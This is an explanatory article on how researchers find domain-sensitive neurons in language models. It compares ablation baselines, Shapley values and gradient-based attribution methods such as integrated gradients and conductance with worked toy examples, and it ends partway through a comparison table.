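# Finding domain-sensitive neurons in language models with Shapley-style attribution, and how far the scores can be trusted

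## What it means for a neuron to be sensitive to a domain

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which contain hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers score these neurons to find the ones that matter most when the model works in a particular domain, such as law, medicine or arithmetic. A neuron that scores high on a domain's data is called domain-sensitive. The scores often come from gradient formulas, which estimate how much the model's output would change if the neuron's activation, the value it outputs, were different. Some of these formulas are related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among cooperating parts. Researchers can also estimate the Shapley value more directly by removing neurons in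 many different combinations, but this takes more computation.

Finding domain-sensitive neurons can help explain how a model works. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses them to investigate whether a model does arithmetic and social reasoning with the same parts. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving a model in one field by fine-tuning only the neurons responsible for it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) aims to keep the parts of a model that one task needs and prune the rest. Scores could also help route queries, so that a legal question goes to the model, or the part of a model, best suited to it.

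### Neurons and activations

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on each token separately. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the standard form of the feed-forward block:

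$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sigma(x\,W_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a matrix that expands it into a longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a matrix that returns the result to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer list. Its activation is the number $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, where $k_j$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$. The block's output is the sum $s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots$, where $v_j$ is the neuron's row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's representation. Many recent models use a gated version, in which the activation is the product of two such numbers. In either version, a neuron has a separate activation at every token.

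Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in models of two to four billion parameters. The larger Qwen3-8B has 442,368, in 36 layers of 12,288 each, according to the configuration file published by Alibaba's Qwen team. Onami and colleagues select 5,529 units as the top 0.5% in the same model, which implies that they scored about 1.1 million. Their results cover attention units (the query, key and value outputs) as well as feed-forward ones. If the two factors of each gated neuron also count separately, the total is 36 × (2 × 12,288 + 4,096 + 2 × 1,024) = 1,105,920. This total is inferred from the architecture, but 0.5% of it is 5,529.6, which is consistent with the number they selected.

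*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses "neuron" even more loosely, to mean any single dimension of any representation inside the network. "The top 1% of neurons" can therefore mean quite different things in two studies. Below, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a feed-forward block, unless a study also scores something else.

The meaning of "domain" also varies between papers. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, define it as a corpus of documents sharing a common topic, and their main experiments use product categories of Amazon reviews as domains. They also point out that a review of a book and an encyclopedia article about it may share a vocabulary but differ in purpose. Onami and colleagues represent the legal domain with multiple-choice questions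 from three benchmarks, on Chinese, US and Swiss law. A neuron that scores highly on those questions might respond to legal content, to the multiple-choice format or to the language of the text. Comparing the results with those for medical questions in the same format helps to distinguish these explanations, but "legal neuron" still only means a neuron that scored highly on a particular legal dataset.

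### Four claims about a neuron and a domain

Calling a neuron "legal" can mean that it is active on legal text, that its activation distinguishes legal text from other text, that the model's output on legal text depends on it, or that the model's output depends on it only for legal text. Writers often conflate these claims, although they need different evidence.

Activity is the easiest to measure and the least informative. *SelectInfer* (2026) compares the 40% most active neurons in each layer of Llama3.2-3B on question answering, summarization and translation. Any two of the three lists share roughly 68 to 72% of their neurons, and about 60% of each list appears on all three. If activity on each dataset were independent of the others, these figures would be about 40% and 16%. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that most of the neurons a given task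 activates are active on other tasks, some of them on 15 tasks. A large activation also doesn't guarantee any effect on the answer, because a later layer may cancel it, as Zhang and colleagues note.

A label is decodable if a simple classifier can predict it from a model's activations. Durrani and colleagues tested this for grammatical labels by training a linear classifier on the activations of frozen models and ranking neurons by the classifier's weights. In BERT, an early transformer, the classifier tagged parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy using 400 of the 9,984 neurons, against 96.04% using all of them. They checked the ranking by setting activations to zero in the classifier's input, which left the language model unchanged, so the experiment shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The same limit would apply to domains, since a neuron that responds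 to the word "plaintiff" indicates that a text is legal even if the neuron has no effect on the model's answer.

A model's output depends on a neuron if changing the neuron's activation changes the output. This is a causal claim, so the direct test is to intervene on the neuron and run the model again. A gradient gives a quick estimate by measuring how fast the output would change if the activation changed slightly, but removing a neuron is usually a larger change. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal support from interventions as strong, from gradients as moderate and from decoding as weak, and they class activation size as only correlational. Attribution scores estimate dependence, and they are faithful to the degree that they predict the effects of interventions.

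Li and Subramani point out that a part of a network may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, so a part the model depends on for legal questions may not be specific to them. They therefore compute a specificity gap. For task A, this is the drop in accuracy when they disable the parts selected for A, minus the average drop on A when they disable the parts selected for other tasks. When they used an integrated-gradients method to select attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, meaning that disabling another task's parts did about as much harm as disabling the task's own. Individual neurons were considerably more specific.

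A large gap for A doesn't prove that the parts selected for A are specific to it. The gap will also be large if those parts are vital to every task and the parts selected for other tasks matter little to any. Han and colleagues guard against this mistake by checking both whether performance on a domain's tasks drops most when its own neurons are removed and whether removing those neurons does most of its damage in that domain. Here, a domain-specific neuron is one whose removal harms one domain and leaves the others largely intact.

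### Ranking by score and ranking by contrast

It is easy to mistake a neuron's high score on a domain for evidence that the neuron is specific to that domain. In a made-up example, each score estimates how much the model's output would fall if the neuron were absent.

| Neuron | Legal text | General text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 20 |

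Ranking by score on legal text picks neuron A, while ranking by contrast, whether as a difference or a ratio, picks B. Both rankings are valid, but they serve different purposes. A is relevant to finding out what the model needs to answer a legal question, and pruning it would do serious damage. For changing the model's legal behavior and nothing else, B is the better place to start.

Neuron A is domain-sensitive for law, and it is a shared neuron if it also ranks near the top for other domains. Neuron B is only a candidate for a domain-specific neuron, because its score of 0.01 comes from general text and we can't tell from it whether B also matters for medicine or tax accounting. Contrast is also less reliable when the scores are small. A neuron scoring 0.002 on legal text and 0.0001 on general text has the same ratio as B, but the difference may well be noise.

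Onami and colleagues compromise by ranking neurons by score, then deleting from each task's list any neuron that appears on the lists for all seven tasks. This removes neurons like A, but it keeps neurons like B only if their scores were high enough to make a list.

### Ablation: zero, mean and swapped-in values

To test whether the output depends on a neuron, researchers ablate it, replacing its activation with a baseline value while the model runs, and measure how much the output changes. The model still needs a value for the neuron to compute its output, so every ablation has to supply one, and the choice of value affects what the ablation tests.

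Zero ablation measures what happens when the neuron contributes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which applies it to attention heads, treats a unit's output as an average plus a deviation that varies with the input, and zero ablation removes both. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the zero point as arbitrary, and zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. If a neuron's activation is always near 2, later layers have never received a zero from it, and part of the damage may come from that unfamiliar value.

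Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes what varies, so it measures how much the output depends on that variation. The choice of reference set therefore determines whether a neuron that merely marks a text as legal counts as important. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on every legal question and about 0 on other text, replacing it with its mean over legal questions changes almost nothing, and the neuron looks irrelevant. Replacing it with its mean over general text removes the signal that the text is legal.

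A third option is to swap in the neuron's activation from another input, which may be random or a deliberate near-copy of the original. Han and colleagues use near-copies such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", which differ in one digit and have different answers. This swap tests whether the neuron carries the information that separates the two problems. A neuron that does the same thing on both will show no effect, even if it is essential. Li and Janson (2024) also point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that near-copies are hard to write for many tasks.

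Li and Janson divide the damage into deletion, the loss of information that the unit carried, and spoofing, the confusion that the substitute value causes. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that hurts the model least. They tested this on the early model GPT-2-small, using a task in which it completes a sentence with the right name. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under this constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. These results suggest that most of the apparent importance under zero and mean ablation came from the substitute value.

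Zero is sometimes the milder choice. In the image-recognition networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. The choice can also make little difference, as Han and colleagues report similar results with swapped-in values, means and zeros.

### Score, select and ablate

Most studies of domain-sensitive neurons follow the same procedure, with a decision to make at each step.

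1. Choose domain data. Onami and colleagues score neurons on one part of each dataset and test on another, so that the selection cannot profit from the test questions.
2. Choose an output to explain. Onami and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer. Han and colleagues use the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct continuation and for the alternative.
3. Score each neuron. Ablating a million units one at a time would take a million runs of the model per question, so both groups multiply an activation, or a difference between activations, by a gradient, which covers all the units at once.
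4. Average over examples. If a neuron helps on half the questions and hurts equally on the rest, its average is zero. Some researchers average absolute values for this reason.
5. Select the top fraction. Onami and colleagues settled on 0.5% after also trying 0.3% and 1%; at 1%, ablation ruined nearly every task. Han and colleagues mainly use 0.1%.
6. Ablate the selected neurons together and measure the loss of accuracy.
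7. Compare with the loss from ablating an equal number of random neurons.

Li and Subramani list the top 10% of neurons for each example separately, rather than averaging scores across examples, and keep the neurons that appear in at least half of the lists. In the median case, the neurons they keep make up only about 4% of an example's list. A ranking by average score may therefore describe the dataset well but few of its individual questions.

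The random comparison also depends on how researchers draw the neurons. Onami and colleagues draw uniformly from all the units they score. In Qwen3-8B, four in five of those units belong to feed-forward blocks, so a random set is mostly feed-forward. In some of their other models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the top-scoring units cluster in attention, so the selected and random sets differ in type as well as score. Li and Subramani's comparison is fairer because they match the random set to the selected one in both type and number.

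Neuron A from the example above would easily pass that test, because removing it harms legal answers far more than removing a typical neuron does. We would also have to measure how removing A affects other domains to discover that it is not specific to law.

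## The Shapley value and its gradient approximations

Ablating neurons one at a time can give misleading scores when the neurons interact. If two neurons supply the same evidence and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless. If two neurons only work as a pair, removing either one destroys the whole effect, so each seems to deserve full credit for it.

Two small functions illustrate these cases. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two neurons, each equal to 1 on the current input and 0 after ablation.

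- Backup neurons: $f = \min(1, a+b)$. The output is 1 if at least one neuron is active.
- Neurons that need each other: $f = ab$. The output is 1 only if both are active.

In both cases the output is 1 with both neurons and 0 with neither, so the pair's total contribution is 1. Single ablation, which removes one neuron and leaves the other in place, gives each backup neuron a score of 0, for a total of 0, and each neuron in the second pair a score of 1, for a total of 2. Shapley values always add up to the correct total, but they take a lot of computation. Gradient formulas take much less. Some of them match the Shapley value on these examples, and others have the same errors as single ablation.

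### The Shapley value of a neuron

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function, which gives the earnings of every possible team. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the full team's earnings among its members. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats parts of a neural network as the players. It uses the filters of image-recognition networks, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions, but the definition works equally well for the neurons of a language model.

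Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ neurons, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the neurons in $S$ work normally and all the others stay at their baselines. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is neuron $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, the change in output when $i$ joins the neurons in $S$. If the neurons join the model one at a time in random order, the weight in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the neurons in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the neuron's average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

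Two neurons can join in two orders, and the Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over both. If the neurons back each other up, $a$ contributes 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is ½. If they need each other, $a$ contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which also averages to ½. Neuron $b$ gets ½ in both cases too.

The scores now add up correctly, but they no longer distinguish the two cases. We can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether removing that neuron alone would do no damage or destroy the whole effect. Single ablation shows which, so the Shapley value can't simply replace it.

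The formula also leaves the choice of value function open. Ghorbani and Zou mainly use accuracy over a batch of images, while a study of legal questions might use the probability of the correct answer. They remove filters by mean ablation, using validation images as the reference set. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for scoring input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They describe three common versions. The researcher can give absent features fixed baseline values, average over many baselines, or average over the values that naturally accompany the features still present. The third version avoids combinations that would never occur in practice, but requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. That would be very difficult for hundreds of thousands of neurons,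 and the methods below all use baselines instead.

Shapley's rule has four properties, or axioms, which Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out as follows.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full model's output and its output with every neuron at its baseline.
- Symmetry: two neurons get the same score if they make the same contribution to every set that contains neither of them.
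- Null player: a neuron gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the output.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, a neuron's score is the sum of its scores under those two. (Cai states a slightly more general version, which also allows weighted sums.)

No other rule has all four properties. Single ablation lacks the first, as the two examples show. Ghorbani and Zou write the total as $v(N)$ alone, which is correct only if $v(\varnothing)$ is zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model might still be right about a quarter of the time with all its neurons ablated, and the scores would sum to the full model's accuracy minus that baseline.

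Because Shapley values are additive, a neuron's average Shapley value over a hundred legal questions is exactly its Shapley value for the model's average output on those questions. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of several hospitals that can't share their data. Each hospital can score the neurons on its own patients, and researchers can then combine the results. The axioms constrain how credit is divided, but they don't guarantee that a neuron's score predicts the effect of any particular ablation.

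Computing the formula exactly requires one run of the model for every subset of neurons, or $2^n$ runs. For the 442,368 feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-8B, that number has more than 133,000 digits. Researchers can instead estimate the average from randomly sampled orders, as Ghorbani and Zou do, but going through a single order one neuron at a time would still take 442,368 runs, so most studies of neurons in large language models use gradients.

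### Gradient × activation

Let $F$ be the model's output, $h_j$ the activation of neuron $j$, and $b_j$ its baseline. Ablating the neuron moves its activation from $h_j$ to $b_j$. If the output changed at a constant rate along the way, the loss of output would equal that rate times the distance. Gradient × activation uses the rate at the starting point:

$$F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_j = b_j) \;\approx\; (h_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}$$

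This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line. It takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all the neurons.

With a zero baseline, the score is the activation times the gradient. When the baseline activations come from a second, minimally different input, the method is called attribution patching and needs one more forward pass. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with attribution patching on language model components, including individual feed-forward neurons. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) credits Molchanov and colleagues with using the activation-times-gradient formula in pruning, where the sign is reversed because the score estimates the rise in the network's loss.

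Cai proves that gradient × activation is also a first-order approximation of the Shapley value. If the output is linear in the activations, a neuron makes the same marginal contribution regardless of which neurons were added before it. Averaging over orders doesn't change that contribution, so single ablation, gradient × activation and the Shapley value all give the same score. They differ only when neurons interact or the output is nonlinear in an individual neuron's activation.

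Gradient × activation gives the same scores as single ablation on the two examples. With backup neurons, $a + b$ is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either activation has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, as are both scores. With $f = ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b = 1$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a = 1$, so each neuron scores 1.

Gradient × activation approximates the effect of ablating a single neuron, but it can misstate that effect in either direction. The score can be too small when the output depends on a neuron but the gradient is close to zero at its current activation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) calls this problem saturation. The score can also be too large. In an example adapted from that paper, the output is $\max(h - 1, 0)$ and the activation $h$ is 1.1, so the output is 0.1. The gradient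 is 1, which makes the score 1.1, but removing the neuron lowers the output by only 0.1.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual activations, then averaging:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (h_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\Big(b + \alpha(h - b)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $h$ and $b$ are lists of activations and baselines for a set of neurons, such as one layer. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, all the activations move together in a straight line from $b$ to $h$. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over $m$ steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass.

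For the backup neurons, both activations equal $\alpha$ at each point on the path, so their sum is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches the cap at $\alpha = ½$, and 0 afterwards. It averages ½, so each neuron scores ½. For $f = ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b = \alpha$, which also averages ½. In both examples, integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley value.

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual activations and the output at the baseline. This property is efficiency, usually called completeness in work on gradient methods. It holds because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. With a finite number of steps, the scores add up to the difference only approximately.

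The result depends on moving all the neurons together. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, score feed-forward neurons in the LLaMA 2 models with a zero baseline, but their printed formula varies the activation of only one neuron. If the rest stay at their normal values, adding up the gradient along the path gives exactly the change in output from ablating that neuron alone. The method would then be a slow way to compute single-neuron ablation, and two neurons that back each other up would again score 0. Their software may well scale a whole layer at once, since a separate path for each neuron would be extremely slow, but the printed formula isn't enough to confirm this.

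Neurons in different layers are harder to handle, because scaling down an early neuron also changes the activations of later ones. Researchers can apply integrated gradients to one layer at a time, with a separate path for each. Alternatively, they can give every neuron a coefficient that runs from 0 (its baseline) to 1 (normal operation) and raise all the coefficients together. This single path covers every layer, and a neuron's score is the average gradient along it with respect to that neuron's coefficient. Arora and colleagues define such a coefficient for their own method, using it to blend the activation that a component computes with its activation on another input.

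### Why the two methods agree to second order

As *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains, the Shapley value switches parts of the model from their baselines to their actual values one at a time, so it only uses outputs with each part fully on or fully off. Integrated gradients uses the values in between. The two still give the same scores whenever the output is quadratic, meaning that it has no terms of higher degree than squares and products of two activations.

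To see why, suppose that $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, and that $\theta$ is the list of parts we want to score. The parts may be activations or weights, and removing one sets it to zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ at the full model. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, in which the entry $H_{ij}$ measures how changing part $i$ alters the gradient for part $j$. Finally, let $\theta_S$ be a copy of $\theta$ with zeros for every part outside $S$. If $L$ is quadratic, then removing the parts in $S$ gives

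$$L(\theta - \theta_S) = L(\theta) - g^\top\theta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_S^\top H\,\theta_S$$

Now remove one more part, $j$. Subtracting the loss before this step from the loss after it gives the additional cost:

$$-g_j\theta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{jj}\theta_j^2 + \theta_j\sum_{i \in S} H_{ji}\theta_i$$

The first two terms are the same whichever parts have already gone. Only the third depends on $S$. In a random order, any other part $i$ goes before $j$ exactly half the time, so the third term averages to half of the sum over all the other parts. Adding the three terms gives the Shapley cost of removing part $j$:

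$$C_j = -g_j\theta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_j\,(H\theta)_j$$

where $(H\theta)_j$ is the sum of $H_{ji}\theta_i$ over all parts $i$, including $j$ itself. Cai proves this result for the value of keeping a part, which has the opposite sign. For nonzero baselines, $\theta$ becomes the list of differences from the baseline.

Integrated gradients follows a path from 0 to $\theta$. At the point $\alpha\theta$, the gradient of a quadratic loss is $g - (1-\alpha)H\theta$. Its average over the path is $g - \tfrac{1}{2}H\theta$, so

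$$\mathrm{IG}_j = g_j\theta_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_j\,(H\theta)_j = -C_j$$

The sign differs because integrated gradients measures the change in loss from adding the part, while $C_j$ measures the change from removing it. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by showing that integrated gradients gives each variable half of every second-order interaction involving it.

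The Hessian for all the feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-8B would have about 196 billion entries, but the formula uses only the product $H\theta$, which standard software can compute without building the full matrix. Cai says this takes one extra backward pass. Alternatively, if the loss is exactly quadratic, the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at its midpoint, so one forward and one backward pass with every part at half strength would be enough.

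The same calculation appears in research on training data, where the players are training examples instead of neurons. Cai took the idea from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), and *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) uses the same averaging step to choose data for fine-tuning. The Shapley score also reduces to an older pruning formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{jj}\theta_j^2$, if the gradient is zero and the parts don't interact. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* describes how LeCun and colleagues reached this formula by dropping the gradient term and ignoring interactions between parts.

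The interactions matter most when researchers remove many parts together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which analyzes the removal of a set of weights, points out that a first-order ranking can miss weights that matter only in combination and can misjudge the effect of removing several high-scoring weights at once. Removing only a small fraction of the weights doesn't guarantee that these errors are small.

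The practical benefit of the second-order term is less clear. Cai tested it on heatmaps that show which regions of an image matter to a recognition network. On ResNet-50, adding the term raised a combined measure of heatmap quality from 78.64 to 78.77 and increased the time to process 50,000 images from 30 to 40 minutes. However, only an averaging step and a simple classifier came after the layer under study, which left little room for interactions. By contrast, neurons in the middle of a language model have many non-linear layers after them.

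A second-order formula can also fail completely when the output isn't quadratic. For $f = ab$ the formula is exact and gives each neuron $1 - ½ = ½$. For the backup neurons, the output is flat around $a = b = 1$, so the gradient and the Hessian are both zero and the formula gives 0, as single ablation does. Integrated gradients gives ½ because its path passes through the region where the neurons affect the output. The two methods therefore agree only when the quadratic approximation is accurate all the way to the baseline.

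### Where the two methods differ

The Shapley value and integrated gradients first differ at third order. An example is $f = x_1^2 x_2$, with both activations equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Removing either neuron brings the output to 0, so each contributes 1 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first, which gives each a Shapley value of ½. On the integrated gradients path, both activations equal $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, which averages to ⅔, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1^2 = \alpha^2$, which averages to ⅓.

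*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule by expanding the output around the baseline into effects of single variables and interactions among several. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. Integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1^2x_2$ is split two to one between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Single ablation credits every member with the whole interaction. In one example, a model recognizes a study room with the function $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value credits the book with $3 + \frac{2}{3}$, while single ablation credits it with 5.

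With a zero baseline, gradient × activation multiplies each term by the variable's exponent. For $x_1^2x_2$ with both variables equal to 1, it gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 1, a total of 3 for an output of 1. Integrated gradients also divides each term by the sum of its exponents, so the scores add up to the output. Deng and colleagues list gradient × activation as counting only a variable's own first-order effect, but that can't be right for $f = ab$. When $a = b = 1$, both neurons score 1, even though neither has any effect alone.

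Integrated gradients can also differ from the Shapley value when activations are unequal, by giving more credit to the larger one. Suppose the first backup neuron has an activation of 2 instead of 1, so $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Either neuron alone still brings $\min(1, a+b)$ to its cap, so the Shapley value still gives each of them ½. Along the integrated-gradients path, the sum is $3\alpha$, which reaches the cap at $\alpha = ⅓$. Neuron $a$ therefore scores $2 \times ⅓ = ⅔$, and $b$ scores ⅓.

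The better way to divide credit among neurons depends on the purpose. Researchers who plan to ablate whole neurons have some reason to prefer the Shapley value, because it uses the same on-or-off comparison. Integrated gradients also depends on how the model responds to neurons at partial strength, which an ordinary ablation experiment doesn't test.

### Conductance

Integrated gradients often starts from a baseline input, such as a black image or a zero vector in place of each token, and scores the parts of the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden neurons. Their score, conductance, measures how much of the input's attribution passes through a given neuron. For a neuron with activation $y$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, it is

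$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The first derivative measures how the neuron affects the output, and the second measures how input $i$ affects the neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then simplified the formula. Together, the terms $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ add up to the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

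$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

To compute this, a researcher runs the model on a series of inputs between the baseline and the real one, multiplies the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation since the previous step, and adds up the products. The same runs can be used for every layer.

Conductance is therefore a form of integrated gradients on the hidden layer, taken along the curve that the hidden activations follow as the input changes. The shape of this curve can affect the scores. If both backup neurons become active at the same rate, each scores ½. If $a$ reaches 1 before $b$ begins to rise, $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores 0. The second case resembles using a single order from the Shapley calculation, with the input path determining which neuron comes first.

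The integrated-gradients formula in Arora and colleagues' comparison also moves from one input to another, but it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the neuron's activation, instead of multiplying each gradient by the change at that step. The two calculations agree if the activation changes at a steady rate. Otherwise they can differ, and the simpler formula's scores may not add up to the change in output.

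Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the conductances of a hidden layer's neurons add up to the total change in output, provided the input affects the output only through that layer. In a transformer, each feed-forward block adds its result to a vector that bypasses the block. The neurons of a single block therefore carry only part of the input's effect, and their conductances generally won't add up to the total change.

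Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring filters in an image-recognition network for each of 100 images and compared their scores with the effect of removing each filter alone. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that this test favors gradient × activation, since removing one filter at a time is very similar to measuring a gradient. Conductance did better when they used the scores to choose filters as features for a new classifier. Across four small image-classification tasks, classifiers using five filters averaged 68.85% accuracy with conductance and 56.94% with gradient × activation. With 20 filters, the averages were closer, at 87.79% and 84.39%.

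Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of removing many neurons at once. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they ablated the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The average error in the second layer was about 255 for both conductance and gradient × activation. Completeness only guarantees that the scores of all the neurons add up to the right total, so a complete method can still be wrong about a subset. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that the two methods may not perform equally well elsewhere, and they generally advise against gradient × activation because of saturation.

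### Averaging over baselines

Every score so far depends on a baseline, and a single baseline may be unrepresentative. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_j = \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[(h_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\Big(b + \alpha(h - b)\Big)\,d\alpha\right]$$

A researcher can draw a random baseline and a random point on its path, compute one gradient there, and repeat. The average approaches the value they would get by following a complete path for each baseline. Arora and colleagues use this shortcut with paired inputs, where the other member of the pair supplies the baseline.

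The choice of baselines matters for the same reason as the choice of reference set in mean ablation. A neuron that behaves the same way on all legal text will score close to zero if the baselines come from other legal questions, but may not if they come from medical ones.

GradientSHAP is a widely used implementation of the same idea. It also samples random baselines and random points on the path, and usually adds a little noise to the input. Although SHAP methods are based on the Shapley value, GradientSHAP averages gradients along straight paths, so in general it approaches the integrated-gradients scores, not the exact Shapley values. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, apply it to the final layer of ModernBERT, a language model they fine-tuned to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. They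 score the dimensions of that layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They also compute ablation, gradient × activation, integrated gradients and conductance on the same layer, and combine the results because different methods often disagree.

### Passing scores back through the layers

DeepSHAP builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT, which runs the model on the actual input and on a baseline input and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then works backward from the output and divides each unit's difference among the units that feed into it. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the gradient of a non-linear function, which an ordinary backward pass would use, with the total change in the function's output divided by the total change in its input. For the backup neurons, the sum $a + b$ changes by 2 and the output changes by 1, so the ratio is ½ and each neuron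 scores ½. This avoids saturation without a series of intermediate steps.

DeepSHAP uses the same backward procedure, but it interprets the division at each step as a small Shapley calculation, and it can average over several baselines. Deng and colleagues list it with the Shapley value as a method that divides interactions equally. This equal division doesn't carry over to a whole network, because combining exact Shapley values from several steps doesn't always give the exact value for all the steps together. In the unequal case, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, suppose DeepSHAP treats the addition and the cap as separate steps. The addition passes 2 units to $a$ and 1 to $b$, and the cap multiplies both by ⅓. The scores are ⅔ and ⅓, but the true Shapley values are both ½.

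The result can therefore depend on how a programmer breaks up the calculation. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same criticism of DeepLIFT, which can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. On the digit network, DeepLIFT was nevertheless more accurate and much faster than conductance. With its default settings, which use a second rule besides Rescale, its average error in the second layer was about 146, compared with 255 for conductance. It took 15 seconds, while their implementation of conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps.

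This approach is harder to apply to transformers. Attention and gated neurons multiply two changing quantities, and normalization rescales a whole vector at once, so each needs its own backward rule. Arora and colleagues describe several recent methods, including AttnLRP, that modify gradient × activation with special rules for transformer components.

### Comparing the methods

In the table, $n$ is the number of neurons and $m$ is the number of steps or samples. The pass counts are for scoring every neuron on one example. The last two columns give each neuron's score in the original examples, where both activations are 1 and the baseline is zero.

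| Method | Passes per example | Baseline | Treatment of interactions | Backup neurons | Neurons that need each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | $n+1$ forward | Any fixed value, or another input | Gives the whole interaction to every member | 0 | 1 |
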